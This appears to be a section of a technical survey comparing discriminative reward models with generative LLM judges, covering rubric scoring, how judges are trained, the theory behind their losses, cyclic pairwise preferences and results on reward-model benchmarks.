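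When criteria overlap, the formula can count the same merit twice. A fourth criterion for "specific cooking times", for example, would mostly repeat the first. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) remove criteria that largely repeat others and reduce the influence of those whose marks tend to rise and fall together. They can estimate these correlations from the marks, without knowing which responses people prefer. They also rewrite negative criteria as positive ones, such as changing "gives an unsafe time" to "avoids unsafe times", so that no weight needs to be negative.

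Small models' written verdicts on a criterion are often less accurate than judgements read from their probabilities or hidden vectors. Xie and colleagues compared the written verdicts of Qwen3 models with their Yes/No probabilities and with a probe, using labels from GPT-4o as the standard. The probe is a small linear classifier that reads the model's hidden vector at the end of the prompt, much as the scalar head of a discriminative model does. On general requests, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 52%, its probabilities 77% and the probe 88%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, all three were between 89% and 91%.

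The comparison favours the probe, because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the model behind the other two had not. When the team trained the smaller model itself on such labels, its written verdicts reached 90%. But on rubrics for science questions, the same kind of training raised the written verdicts only from 0.44 to 0.71, on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the probe on the untrained model scored 0.84. The probe also shows that a model with a numerical output can use a rubric if its training included one.

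### Why probabilities crowd toward 0 or 1 after reasoning

Token probabilities work best as graded scores when the judge answers immediately. If a judge reasons first and writes "the bundle should cost $16, so this solution is wrong", the next word is almost certain to be "No". The probability of that word mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning. The judge's uncertainty about the solution was in which line of reasoning it would write, and the verdict's probability is computed after that reasoning is fixed.

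In symbols, let r be one possible piece of reasoning. The judge's overall probability of saying yes is

P(Yes) = Σ_r P(r) × P(Yes given r).

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of writing reasoning that finds no error in a solution and a 30% chance of writing reasoning that finds one. The overall probability of "Yes" is then about 0.7. But P(Yes given r), the probability of "Yes" after the judge has written reasoning r, is usually close to 1 if r finds no error and close to 0 if it finds one. A single run therefore returns a score like 0.999 or 0.001, and rarely 0.7.

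*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured how extreme this can get. GPT-OSS-120b read evidence about a factual claim, wrote its reasoning and then gave one of four verdicts, including "conflicting" for evidence that pointed both ways. Over 279 responses, the probability of the verdict it wrote had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge chose a side although the correct label was "conflicting", and that word was never among its 20 most likely tokens. But a probability near 1 doesn't mean that the judge found no grounds for another verdict. A different judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, had taken one side on 44 conflicting claims. When the researchers asked it about the evidence afresh, it identified support on both sides for 29 of them.

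The effect is weaker in some older and smaller models. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of its grades on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, and that of its pairwise choices fell from 0.065 to 0.002. For Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise choices, the standard deviation fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, which helps explain why averaging the two orders still worked so well for that model.

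Reasoning first can therefore make a judge more accurate when it compares two responses but less accurate when it scores each one. When Llama-3.1-8B graded responses using probability-weighted averages, explaining first lowered its accuracy on RewardBench pairs from 79.3% to 72.7%. When it compared the two responses directly, explaining first raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. The explanations were short and came from models that weren't trained as judges, so these results are weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

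The crowding also weakens the remedies described above. If a judge gives contradictory probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the average is 0.5 and the pair stays tied. If it writes a justification before marking each criterion, P(true) − P(false) tends to be close to 1 or −1, so the score is almost a pass or fail mark again.

Running the judge several times restores the gradation. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 pieces of reasoning per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes". For the cable problem the average was 0.0015, so practically every run had found the mistake. For a wrong solution to a harder problem, about the equation of a line, it was 0.438, which suggests that the runs disagreed. It takes less computation to ask the judge for a graded verdict, such as the half-point grades in *CE-RM* or the scale from −3 to 3 in *Think-RM*.

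### How developers train a judge

Many judges are general-purpose models with no special training. The developer writes a prompt and needs no preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 this way. How well this works depends on the model. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. When the model had to answer immediately, it picked the labelled winner 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. When it reasoned first and they took a majority vote over 32 runs, it picked the winner 68% of the time.

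**Supervised training on verdicts** uses ordinary next-token prediction. Each training example is a prompt followed by the right verdict, and the loss is −log of the probability the judge gives the right answer, as in Bradley–Terry training. Zhang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and added examples where the model had to write a correct solution itself, since solving problems and checking solutions draw on related skills. For GRAM, Wang and colleagues first trained the model to write two different responses to a prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then to choose between responses. In the second stage, they set the target probability for the right letter to 0.9 instead of 1 to keep the judge from becoming overconfident. Training on verdicts raised Mahan's answer-only judge from 52% to between 73% and 74%.

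**Training on self-generated reasoning** is for thinking judges. Preference pairs come with a label but no explanation, so the judge has to produce its own:

1. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each training pair.
2. A program compares the verdict with the label and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. The developer trains the judge to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts that remain.
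4. The improved judge writes new reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

The second step is weak because a verdict with two options is right half the time by chance, so bad reasoning often gets through. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model that wrote the reasoning a correct solution to compare with, which they left out of the training examples. Mahan and colleagues found that keeping only the reasoning that led to correct verdicts gave 67.4%, no better than prompting. The judge reached 73.9% when they also used the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts and trained it with DPO to prefer the successful reasoning.

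**Reinforcement learning** trains the judge itself as the policy. Developers usually begin with a short round of supervised training on good reasoning, known as a warm-up or cold start. The judge then writes several pieces of reasoning for the same pair, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that end in the right verdict and 0 to the others. The algorithm makes reasoning that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. No human or reward model has to grade the reasoning, but a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound argument.

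*ConsistRM* (2026) describes two well-known judges from 2025 that follow this plan. RM-R1 first learns to imitate high-quality reasoning, then trains by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek-GRM grades one response at a time and learns through reinforcement learning to write its own evaluation rules and a detailed critique.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only 707 preference pairs for the warm-up. The team selected them from 10,000 by keeping pairs that existing judges got wrong at least once in three attempts, then removing near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these pairs. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong format, and a further reward term based on how well it predicted the strength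 of the preference. In another version, a second model wrote reasoning for the opposite verdict, and the judge learned from the contrast between right and wrong judgments.

The team also tried simpler recipes on the same two base models, with the same training data for all the trained versions. Accuracy on RewardBench was as follows, with the better of the two versions shown for Think-J:

| Recipe | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
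|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no reasoning | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Prompting, with reasoning | 58.8% | 77.5% |
| Supervised training on verdicts | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Supervised training on correct reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Think-J | 84.1% | 85.3% |

The simpler recipes rank differently on the two models, and training on verdicts made Llama worse. Think-J did best on both, which fits Mahan's finding that a judge also needs to learn from its wrong verdicts.

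A pointwise judge is harder to train this way, because a preference pair doesn't contain a correct grade. Hu and colleagues solved this for CE-RM by comparing grades. Their judge first writes criteria from the user's request alone, then grades every response to that request on the same criteria. For each training pair, it writes four sets of criteria and evaluates the preferred and rejected responses twice each under every set.

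Suppose that under one set of criteria, the preferred response gets grades of 8 and 6.5 from two evaluations, and the rejected response gets 7 and 5. The preferred response has the higher grade in three of the four comparisons, so the set of criteria earns a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 earns 1 because 8 is higher than both of the rejected response's grades, while the one that gave 6.5 earns 0.5 because 6.5 is higher than only one of them. For the rejected response, lower grades are better, so the evaluation that gave 5 earns 1 and the one that gave 7 earns 0.5. The judge had 4 billion parameters, and this stage used only about 5,700 preference pairs.

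Jiang and colleagues use a similar comparison but alternate between training a model that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it, keeping one frozen while the other learns. The rubric writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the frozen judge to score the preferred response higher, but a smaller one if the rubric is too long or repetitive.

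## What theory says about the difference

A discriminative reward model, which outputs a number, and an answer-only judge, which outputs a letter, are similar in theory. When trained on the same preference pairs, they minimize nearly the same loss, and both compute their output from a hidden vector. Their clearest formal difference is that scores always put responses in a single order, while pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

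### The shared loss

Wang and colleagues used label smoothing to train GRAM. They set a target probability of 0.9 for the right letter and 0.1, the smoothing factor ε, for the wrong one.

Let d be the logit (the score from the unembedding matrix) of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. If the two letters are the only possible outputs, the right letter has probability σ(d) and the wrong one σ(−d). The loss then simplifies in three steps:

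1. With smoothing, the loss is L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).
2. Since σ(−d) = e^(−d) σ(d), log σ(−d) equals log σ(d) − d.
3. Substituting this into the loss gives L = −log σ(d) + εd.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with d in place of the score gap r_a − r_b. The second term is a penalty that grows with the judge's confidence in the right letter. As d increases, L changes at the rate σ(d) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, that means d = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2:

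| d | Bradley–Terry loss | Penalty, 0.1 × d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Most training pairs have only one label. Without the penalty, the loss on such a pair keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the judge toward certainty. With the penalty, a judge that is 99% sure of the right letter has a higher loss than one that is 90% sure.

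Nothing about the penalty is specific to judges. A developer could add ε(r_a − r_b) to the loss of a discriminative model and get the same formula. What differs is how each model computes d. Let h be the hidden vector at the end of the text, u the weights of the scalar head, and U_A and U_B the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two letters. If response a is the winner and comes first, then

- for a discriminative model, d = u · h(x,a) − u · h(x,b);
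- for a pairwise judge, d = (U_A − U_B) · h(x,a,b).

Both models compute their scores as weighted sums of hidden activations. But the discriminative model has to reduce each response to one number before the responses are compared, while the generative judge receives both responses as input and can compare them inside the network.

GRAM reports that generative models did better than discriminative ones on unfamiliar data. It suggests that the pairwise ranking loss gives such a strong signal that a capable model easily overfits, whereas a generative model has a harder and noisier task because its input combines an instruction and two responses. The paper also shows that the two losses have the same form without label smoothing, which weakens the first part of this explanation. The second part may be right, but it is a conjecture and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

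The identity also doesn't cover pointwise judges. A yes-or-no judge learns to output "Yes" for the preferred response and "No" for the rejected one. If z is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", its loss is −log σ(z_preferred) − log σ(−z_rejected). Adding 100 to both values of z would leave a Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but would add about 100 to this loss. A z of zero therefore means even odds that the response is good, which a score of zero doesn't mean for most discriminative models.

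### Rewards from hidden vectors and rewards from tokens

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, known as an implicit reward model. Razin and colleagues compared it with the scalar head and, in their appendices, with the yes-or-no judge. The three reward formulas are:

- scalar head: r(x,y) = u · h(x,y);
- implicit reward model: r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)];
- yes-or-no judge: r(x,y) = P("Yes" | x, y and the question whether y is correct).

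In the second formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. With β = 0.1, a response that training has made ten times as likely gets a reward of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23.

Implicit reward models tend to rank new responses less accurately than scalar heads do, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. One proposed explanation is that an implicit model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, which is harder.

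Razin's team proved that a model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones and still be unlikely to write a correct one. They multiply the starting model's probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct response now has a reward exactly δ above every incorrect one, so the new model ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of writing a correct response has grown by at most that factor. If the chance was one in a trillion and the factor is 100, the new chance is at most one in ten billion.

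They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 200 more. Each prompt described a ten-point network, the preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response listed the same points in an order that did not form one. On the test pairs, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the scalar head 98.0%. The implicit model also tried to write a cycle once for each training and test network, and never produced a valid one. One attempt per network can't rule out an occasional success, but a model that had to learn to generate cycles in order to verify them would have done much better.

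The team's own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that the backbone stays frozen. For a scalar head, the change is

η × g × h(new) · [h(winner) − h(loser)],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. The response's wording matters only through its hidden vector. In the egg example, the winner's vector minus the loser's is (0.6, −0.2, −0.45). Suppose a reworded version of the winner has the vector (1.4, 0.5, −0.1) and a reworded version of the loser has (1.0, 0.6, 0.3). The products are 0.79 and 0.35, so the step widens the gap between the reworded answers too, even if they share no words with the originals.

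For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term is the similarity of the two hidden vectors times a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For token s in the new response and token t in the preferred one, the coefficient is

ρ = [1 if s = t, otherwise 0] − P(s in t's place) − P(t in s's place) + overlap,

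where the overlap is found by multiplying the two probabilities of each token in the vocabulary and adding up the products.

Suppose the preferred response says "yes", and in both contexts the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each, with the rest spread over many other tokens. The overlap is about 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the new response also says "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. If it says "certainly", ρ is −0.48. Training on "yes" therefore tends to lower the reward of "certainly", although the words mean the same thing here, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other.

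This problem can be severe. In an experiment with short answers, researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the scalar heads were still perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit models prefer disagreement in the reworded answers.

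With ordinary preference data the differences are smaller. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, whose backbones the team trained along with everything else:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Yes-or-no judge | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
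| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths, same source | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, another source | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

Scalar heads generalize better than implicit models to new wording, as the analysis predicts, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were about ten points better on maths and code, which the theory doesn't explain. The researchers also tried a scalar head that reads the average hidden vector of the whole response and an implicit model without π_ref. Neither change removed the gap between the two kinds of model.

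The yes-or-no judges behaved much like the scalar heads, and the mathematics suggests why. The judge's reward always depends on the probability of the same token, "Yes", so the response's own words affect it mainly through the hidden vector. The coefficient for similarity to a preferred response is never negative, so the competition between "yes" and "certainly" doesn't arise. In this theory, generalization depends on whether the reward comes from the hidden vector, as it does for both scalar heads and yes-or-no judges, or from the probabilities of the response's own tokens. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a judge to generalize better just because its output is a word.

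### Why pairwise verdicts can form a cycle

A discriminative model's rankings are always transitive because it gives each response a numerical score r, and if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). The same is true of a pointwise judge when a program compares its average grades. A pairwise judge makes the three comparisons in separate prompts, so it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

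*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that any set of pairwise preferences splits in exactly one way into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.80 each, and C to A with probability 0.55. In log odds, the split is:

| Comparison | Judge's log odds | Part that scores can reproduce | Cyclic part |
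|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The log odds around the loop add up to 3.0. They would add up to zero if they came from scores, so each of the three comparisons has an excess of 1.0. After the excess is removed, A beats C, contrary to the judge's verdict. A scalar model has to discard the last column, and whether this loses anything useful depends on what the column contains.

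Cyclic preferences may be real. Suppose responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on completeness, and C, A, B on brevity. A judge that picks whichever response is better on more criteria will prefer A to B (accuracy and brevity), B to C (accuracy and completeness) and C to A (completeness and brevity). These preferences form a cycle even though the judge has made no mistake. Three labelers who each care about a different one of these criteria would produce the same cycle by majority vote, which is Condorcet's paradox. If each response gets a single score, the scores can match at most two of the three verdicts, but a pairwise judge can match all three. Wang, Zhang and Choi accept that a fully general model of preferences must allow for cycles. They still treat transitivity as a sign of a better judge, partly because they had no curated dataset of cyclic human preferences to test against.

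The measurements fit the view that most cycles are noise. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from groups of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% in every group, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each comparison. Position bias explained some of the cycles but not all. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions gave win rates among 20 models that contained no cycles.

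Real trade-offs between criteria should also appear in close calls, so the higher rate among similar models doesn't show whether cycles are judge errors. The difference between strong and weak judges is better evidence, and Wang, Zhang and Choi found it too. When they combined the verdicts from the two orders, 2.2% of triplets were intransitive for GPT-4o and 21.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the probabilities first reduced these rates to 0.3% and 2.3%. Part of the drop comes from ties, since their definition counts some triplets with a tie as violations and averaging breaks most ties. Still, if the cycles were real preferences, they shouldn't largely disappear when the same judge is read in a better way. *Who can we trust?* (2026) and *ELSPR* (2025) likewise treat cycles as a fault to reduce.

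But a judge that avoids cycles can still rank badly. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge could shuffle the candidates at random and answer every comparison according to that order. It would never contradict itself within a run, yet its ranking would be worthless. Another judge could give the same cyclic verdicts every time. The paper therefore measures both the share of possible cycles that a judge avoids in one run and how well its rankings agree between runs. When three language models ranked people for homelessness services and emergency care, Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. A discriminative model avoids every cycle by construction, so its perfect score on the first measure isn't evidence of its quality.

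Repeated runs can also help to separate the two explanations. A cycle that appears in only some runs is probably noise, while one that persists across runs may reflect a real trade-off or a fixed bias.

Cycles are a problem when a developer needs to pick one winner. Wang and colleagues describe a simple search for GRAM that keeps the best response so far and compares it with the next one. With the cycle above, the winner depends on the order of the responses. C wins if the order is A, B, C; A wins if it is B, C, A; and B wins if it is C, A, B. Scoring each response against a fixed reference gives a ranking without cycles, but the ranking depends on the reference. If C is the reference, B beats it and A doesn't, so B ranks above A even though the judge prefers A in a direct comparison. Xu's team found that changing the baseline model changed the ranking of the others.

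### What written reasoning changes

None of these results explains what happens when a judge reasons before its verdict. The label-smoothing identity concerns one token after a fixed text. A thinking judge writes part of that text itself, so d depends on which reasoning it happens to write. Smoothing the final letter can make the judge less certain of its verdict given that reasoning, but it doesn't make the judge consider other lines of reasoning.

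Razin's formula for yes-or-no judges allows the input to include reasoning, but the analysis takes that text as given, and the team tested only judges that answered immediately. The Hamiltonian cycle result doesn't carry over to thinking judges either, because it shows that a model can recognize a correct response without being able to write one, whereas a thinking judge has to write a correct check. A thinking judge can also check a response step by step, but the theory doesn't establish when that advantage outweighs the risk of a mistake in the reasoning.

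Measurements show mixed effects from having a judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. On MT-Bench, a set of human-labelled comparisons, a brief explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy from 76.5% to 80.0% in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests. It also raised the share of intransitive triplets from 2.3% to 4.0%, so the judge became more accurate but less consistent. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, explaining first left the average disagreement between the two response orders almost unchanged, at about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but more than doubled the average squared disagreement, from 0.037 to 0.083. Fewer pairs produced disagreement, but on those pairs it was almost total, as expected when reasoning pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. This effect explains the pattern of errors, but not whether reasoning will make a given judge more accurate.

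## Tests on fixed pairs of responses

Theory doesn't settle which kind of reward model has higher pairwise accuracy, so researchers have tested both. In a matched comparison, they train both kinds on the same data from the same base model, so any difference in accuracy probably comes from the kind of model. In a leaderboard comparison, they test models that others have released, including the strongest ones. These models also differ in size, base model and training data, so leaderboards rarely show why one model beats another.

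### Matched comparisons

For GRAM, Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, using 40,000 and 400,000 examples. The generative model was a pairwise answer-only judge. The team tested both kinds on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, which come from other sources. The discriminative model did better on the familiar pairs, and the generative one did better on the unfamiliar pairs. The fuller results are for 400,000 examples and include HHH-Alignment, a smaller test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

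| Base model | Test pairs | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HHH-Alignment | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RewardBench | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HHH-Alignment | 76.1% | 77.2% |

An accuracy near 70% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead on familiar pairs is only modest evidence, although it appears with both base models. The six-point gap on RewardBench is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. The generative model also led in all four parts of that benchmark: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

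Changes to the training can matter as much as the kind of model. Adding a language-modelling loss to the training of the 8-billion-parameter discriminative model raised its accuracy to 72.7% on familiar pairs and 77.4% on RewardBench, but the same change made the 3-billion-parameter model worse on both. The full GRAM recipe, which first trains the judge to write pairs of responses, reached 70.4% on familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8-billion-parameter base model. The discriminative models didn't have this first stage, so the 11-point gap on RewardBench between GRAM and the plain discriminative model isn't a like-for-like comparison.

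Mahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same Llama model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On held-out pairs, the discriminative model and the best generative models were both right 73 to 74% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, they reported that the generative models did 10 to 45% better. Each generative score came from a majority vote over 32 runs, so some of that advantage may come from the extra computation. GRAM is now the better evidence because it used more training data and did not need a majority vote.

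Both studies used general requests. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of reward model to judge fiction, where nobody can look up the right answer. Each pair consists of two stories Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, and the story with more upvotes counts as the winner. Upvotes depend on more than quality, so *LitBench* kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes, the vote counts differed by at least 25%, and the winner was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of these pairs. The team therefore removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

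The best discriminative model and the best answer-only judge both picked the winner 78% of the time. The first had 8 billion parameters and the second had 7 billion, and they used different base models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the judges that were prompted but not trained for the task, scored 73%, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Training on the right kind of data therefore made more difference than whether the model output a number or a letter. The prompted judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

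It is less clear how well these models measure quality rather than popularity on one forum. The team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and scored them with the discriminative model. When 46 people compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for the same prompt, they chose the higher-scoring one only 56% of the time.

On familiar pairs, the two kinds of reward model are within about three points of each other. The generative advantage is larger on unfamiliar pairs, but it may depend on how the judge works. In the tests by Razin and colleagues, yes-or-no judges did no better than scalar heads when the wording changed or when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Those judges read one response at a time, while the judges in GRAM and in Mahan's study read both. The advantage may therefore come mostly from comparing the responses directly, rather than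 from writing the verdict as a word. This is a guess based on studies that used different data, and it needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

### Released models on public benchmarks

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, and the best models now score close to its maximum. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI compared 31 leading open models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even negatively with results in best-of-n sampling and policy training.

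Three harder benchmarks have largely taken its place:

- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Most of them contain one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%.
- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can notice a small error when the wrong response looks more polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) counts 1,327 queries about chat, maths, code and safety.
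- JudgeBench takes its pairs from difficult tests, such as programming problems, where one response is objectively correct.

The next table combines scores from Liu's team, from *Skill-RM* (2026) and from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A dash means that none of them reports a score.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
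| ArmoRM, 8B (2024) | Discriminative | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B (2024) | Discriminative | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | Discriminative | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | Discriminative | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | – | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
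| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted judge | – | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Trained thinking judge | 90.9 | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Fast-Slow, Qwen3-8B | Trained thinking judge | 91.9 | – | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Neither kind of model scores highest on every benchmark. The larger Llama-based Skywork model has the highest scores in the table on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Qwen3.5-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters, scores slightly higher than the Skywork model on JudgeBench. Small differences mean little here because papers often report different scores for the same model. For instance, ArmoRM's RM-Bench score is 69.2 in the table but 67.7 in *RightDiff*.

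Comparisons between discriminative reward models and older prompted judges are now misleading. Discriminative models looked much better than prompted judges in 2025 because even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Qwen3.5-27B, which was not trained as a judge, has since raised the score for prompted judges on JudgeBench by 21 points.

The scores can't isolate the effect of a model being discriminative or generative, because other factors affect them at least as much. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training method but have different base models, and the Llama version scores 6 to 10 points higher on the three harder benchmarks. Data also matters. ArmoRM and the Llama-based Skywork model are both discriminative and are the same size, but their scores differ by more than 17 points on each of those benchmarks.

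A prompted judge's benchmark results also depend on the procedure it follows. *Skill-RM* gives a judge a library of criteria, reference material and tools, and instructions for choosing among them and recording evidence before the verdict. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average over the three harder benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2, slightly above the Llama-based Skywork model's 85.6. Pasting the material into the prompt instead lowered the average to 81.0. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, *Skill-RM* raised the JudgeBench score from 67.1 to 85.2 without changing the model's weights.

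A paper's choice of baselines can also create an apparent lead. *RightDiff* claims to surpass all open-source reward models, with 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench for its Qwen3-8B version. Its discriminative baselines include ArmoRM but leave out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Qwen3-8B version scores 93.7 and 82.6. This gap doesn't show that discriminative models are better, since Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million training pairs and RightDiff about 55,000 examples.

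The Fast-Slow judge also starts from Qwen3-8B but was trained on only 20,000 examples, about 1,300 times fewer than the Skywork model. It scores 5.6 points higher than the Skywork model on RM-Bench, 1.8 lower on RewardBench and 1.0 lower on JudgeBench. A thinking judge may therefore need far fewer preference labels, probably in part because Qwen3 had already learned to reason and a scalar head can't write that reasoning out.

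### Subjects that the benchmarks leave out

High scores on public benchmarks don't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested reward models on long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 sets of three reports and 33 sets of four. Reports in a set differ in length by at most 10%, so a preference for longer text is little help. These are some of the results:

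| Model | Kind | Better of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Discriminative | 66.3% | 69.6% |
| Prometheus, 7B (2024) | Trained judge | 50.3% | 31.2% |

The seven large prompted judges scored between 75% and 92% on pairs, and no discriminative model scored above 68.1%. The gap is large even though the test had only 160 pairs, which gives a standard error of three to four points. But these judges were much larger than most of the discriminative models, and Prometheus, a small generative judge, did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 was excellent at comparing two reports but mediocre at choosing among three.

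The labels may also favour the judges. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, produced them by grading the reports with written rubrics, and people then removed the cases where they completely disagreed with the grades. Any preferences of the two models that remain after this check are part of the labels, and a judge such as Gemini 2.5 Flash could well share those preferences.

In *LitBench*, models trained on the subject beat the prompted judges, and *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same for research ideas with newer judges. It built one set of pairs of ideas from accepted and rejected conference papers, and another from papers with high and low citation counts. Released discriminative models scored close to chance, and the Llama-based Skywork model got 50.4% on the conference pairs and 47.3% on the citation pairs. GPT-5.5 got 58.0% and 58.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B,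 the best prompted judge on the conference pairs, got 62.8% and 57.6%. The team then trained an ordinary discriminative model with 8 billion parameters on 19,670 pairs of ideas, and it got 67.8% and 72.4%.

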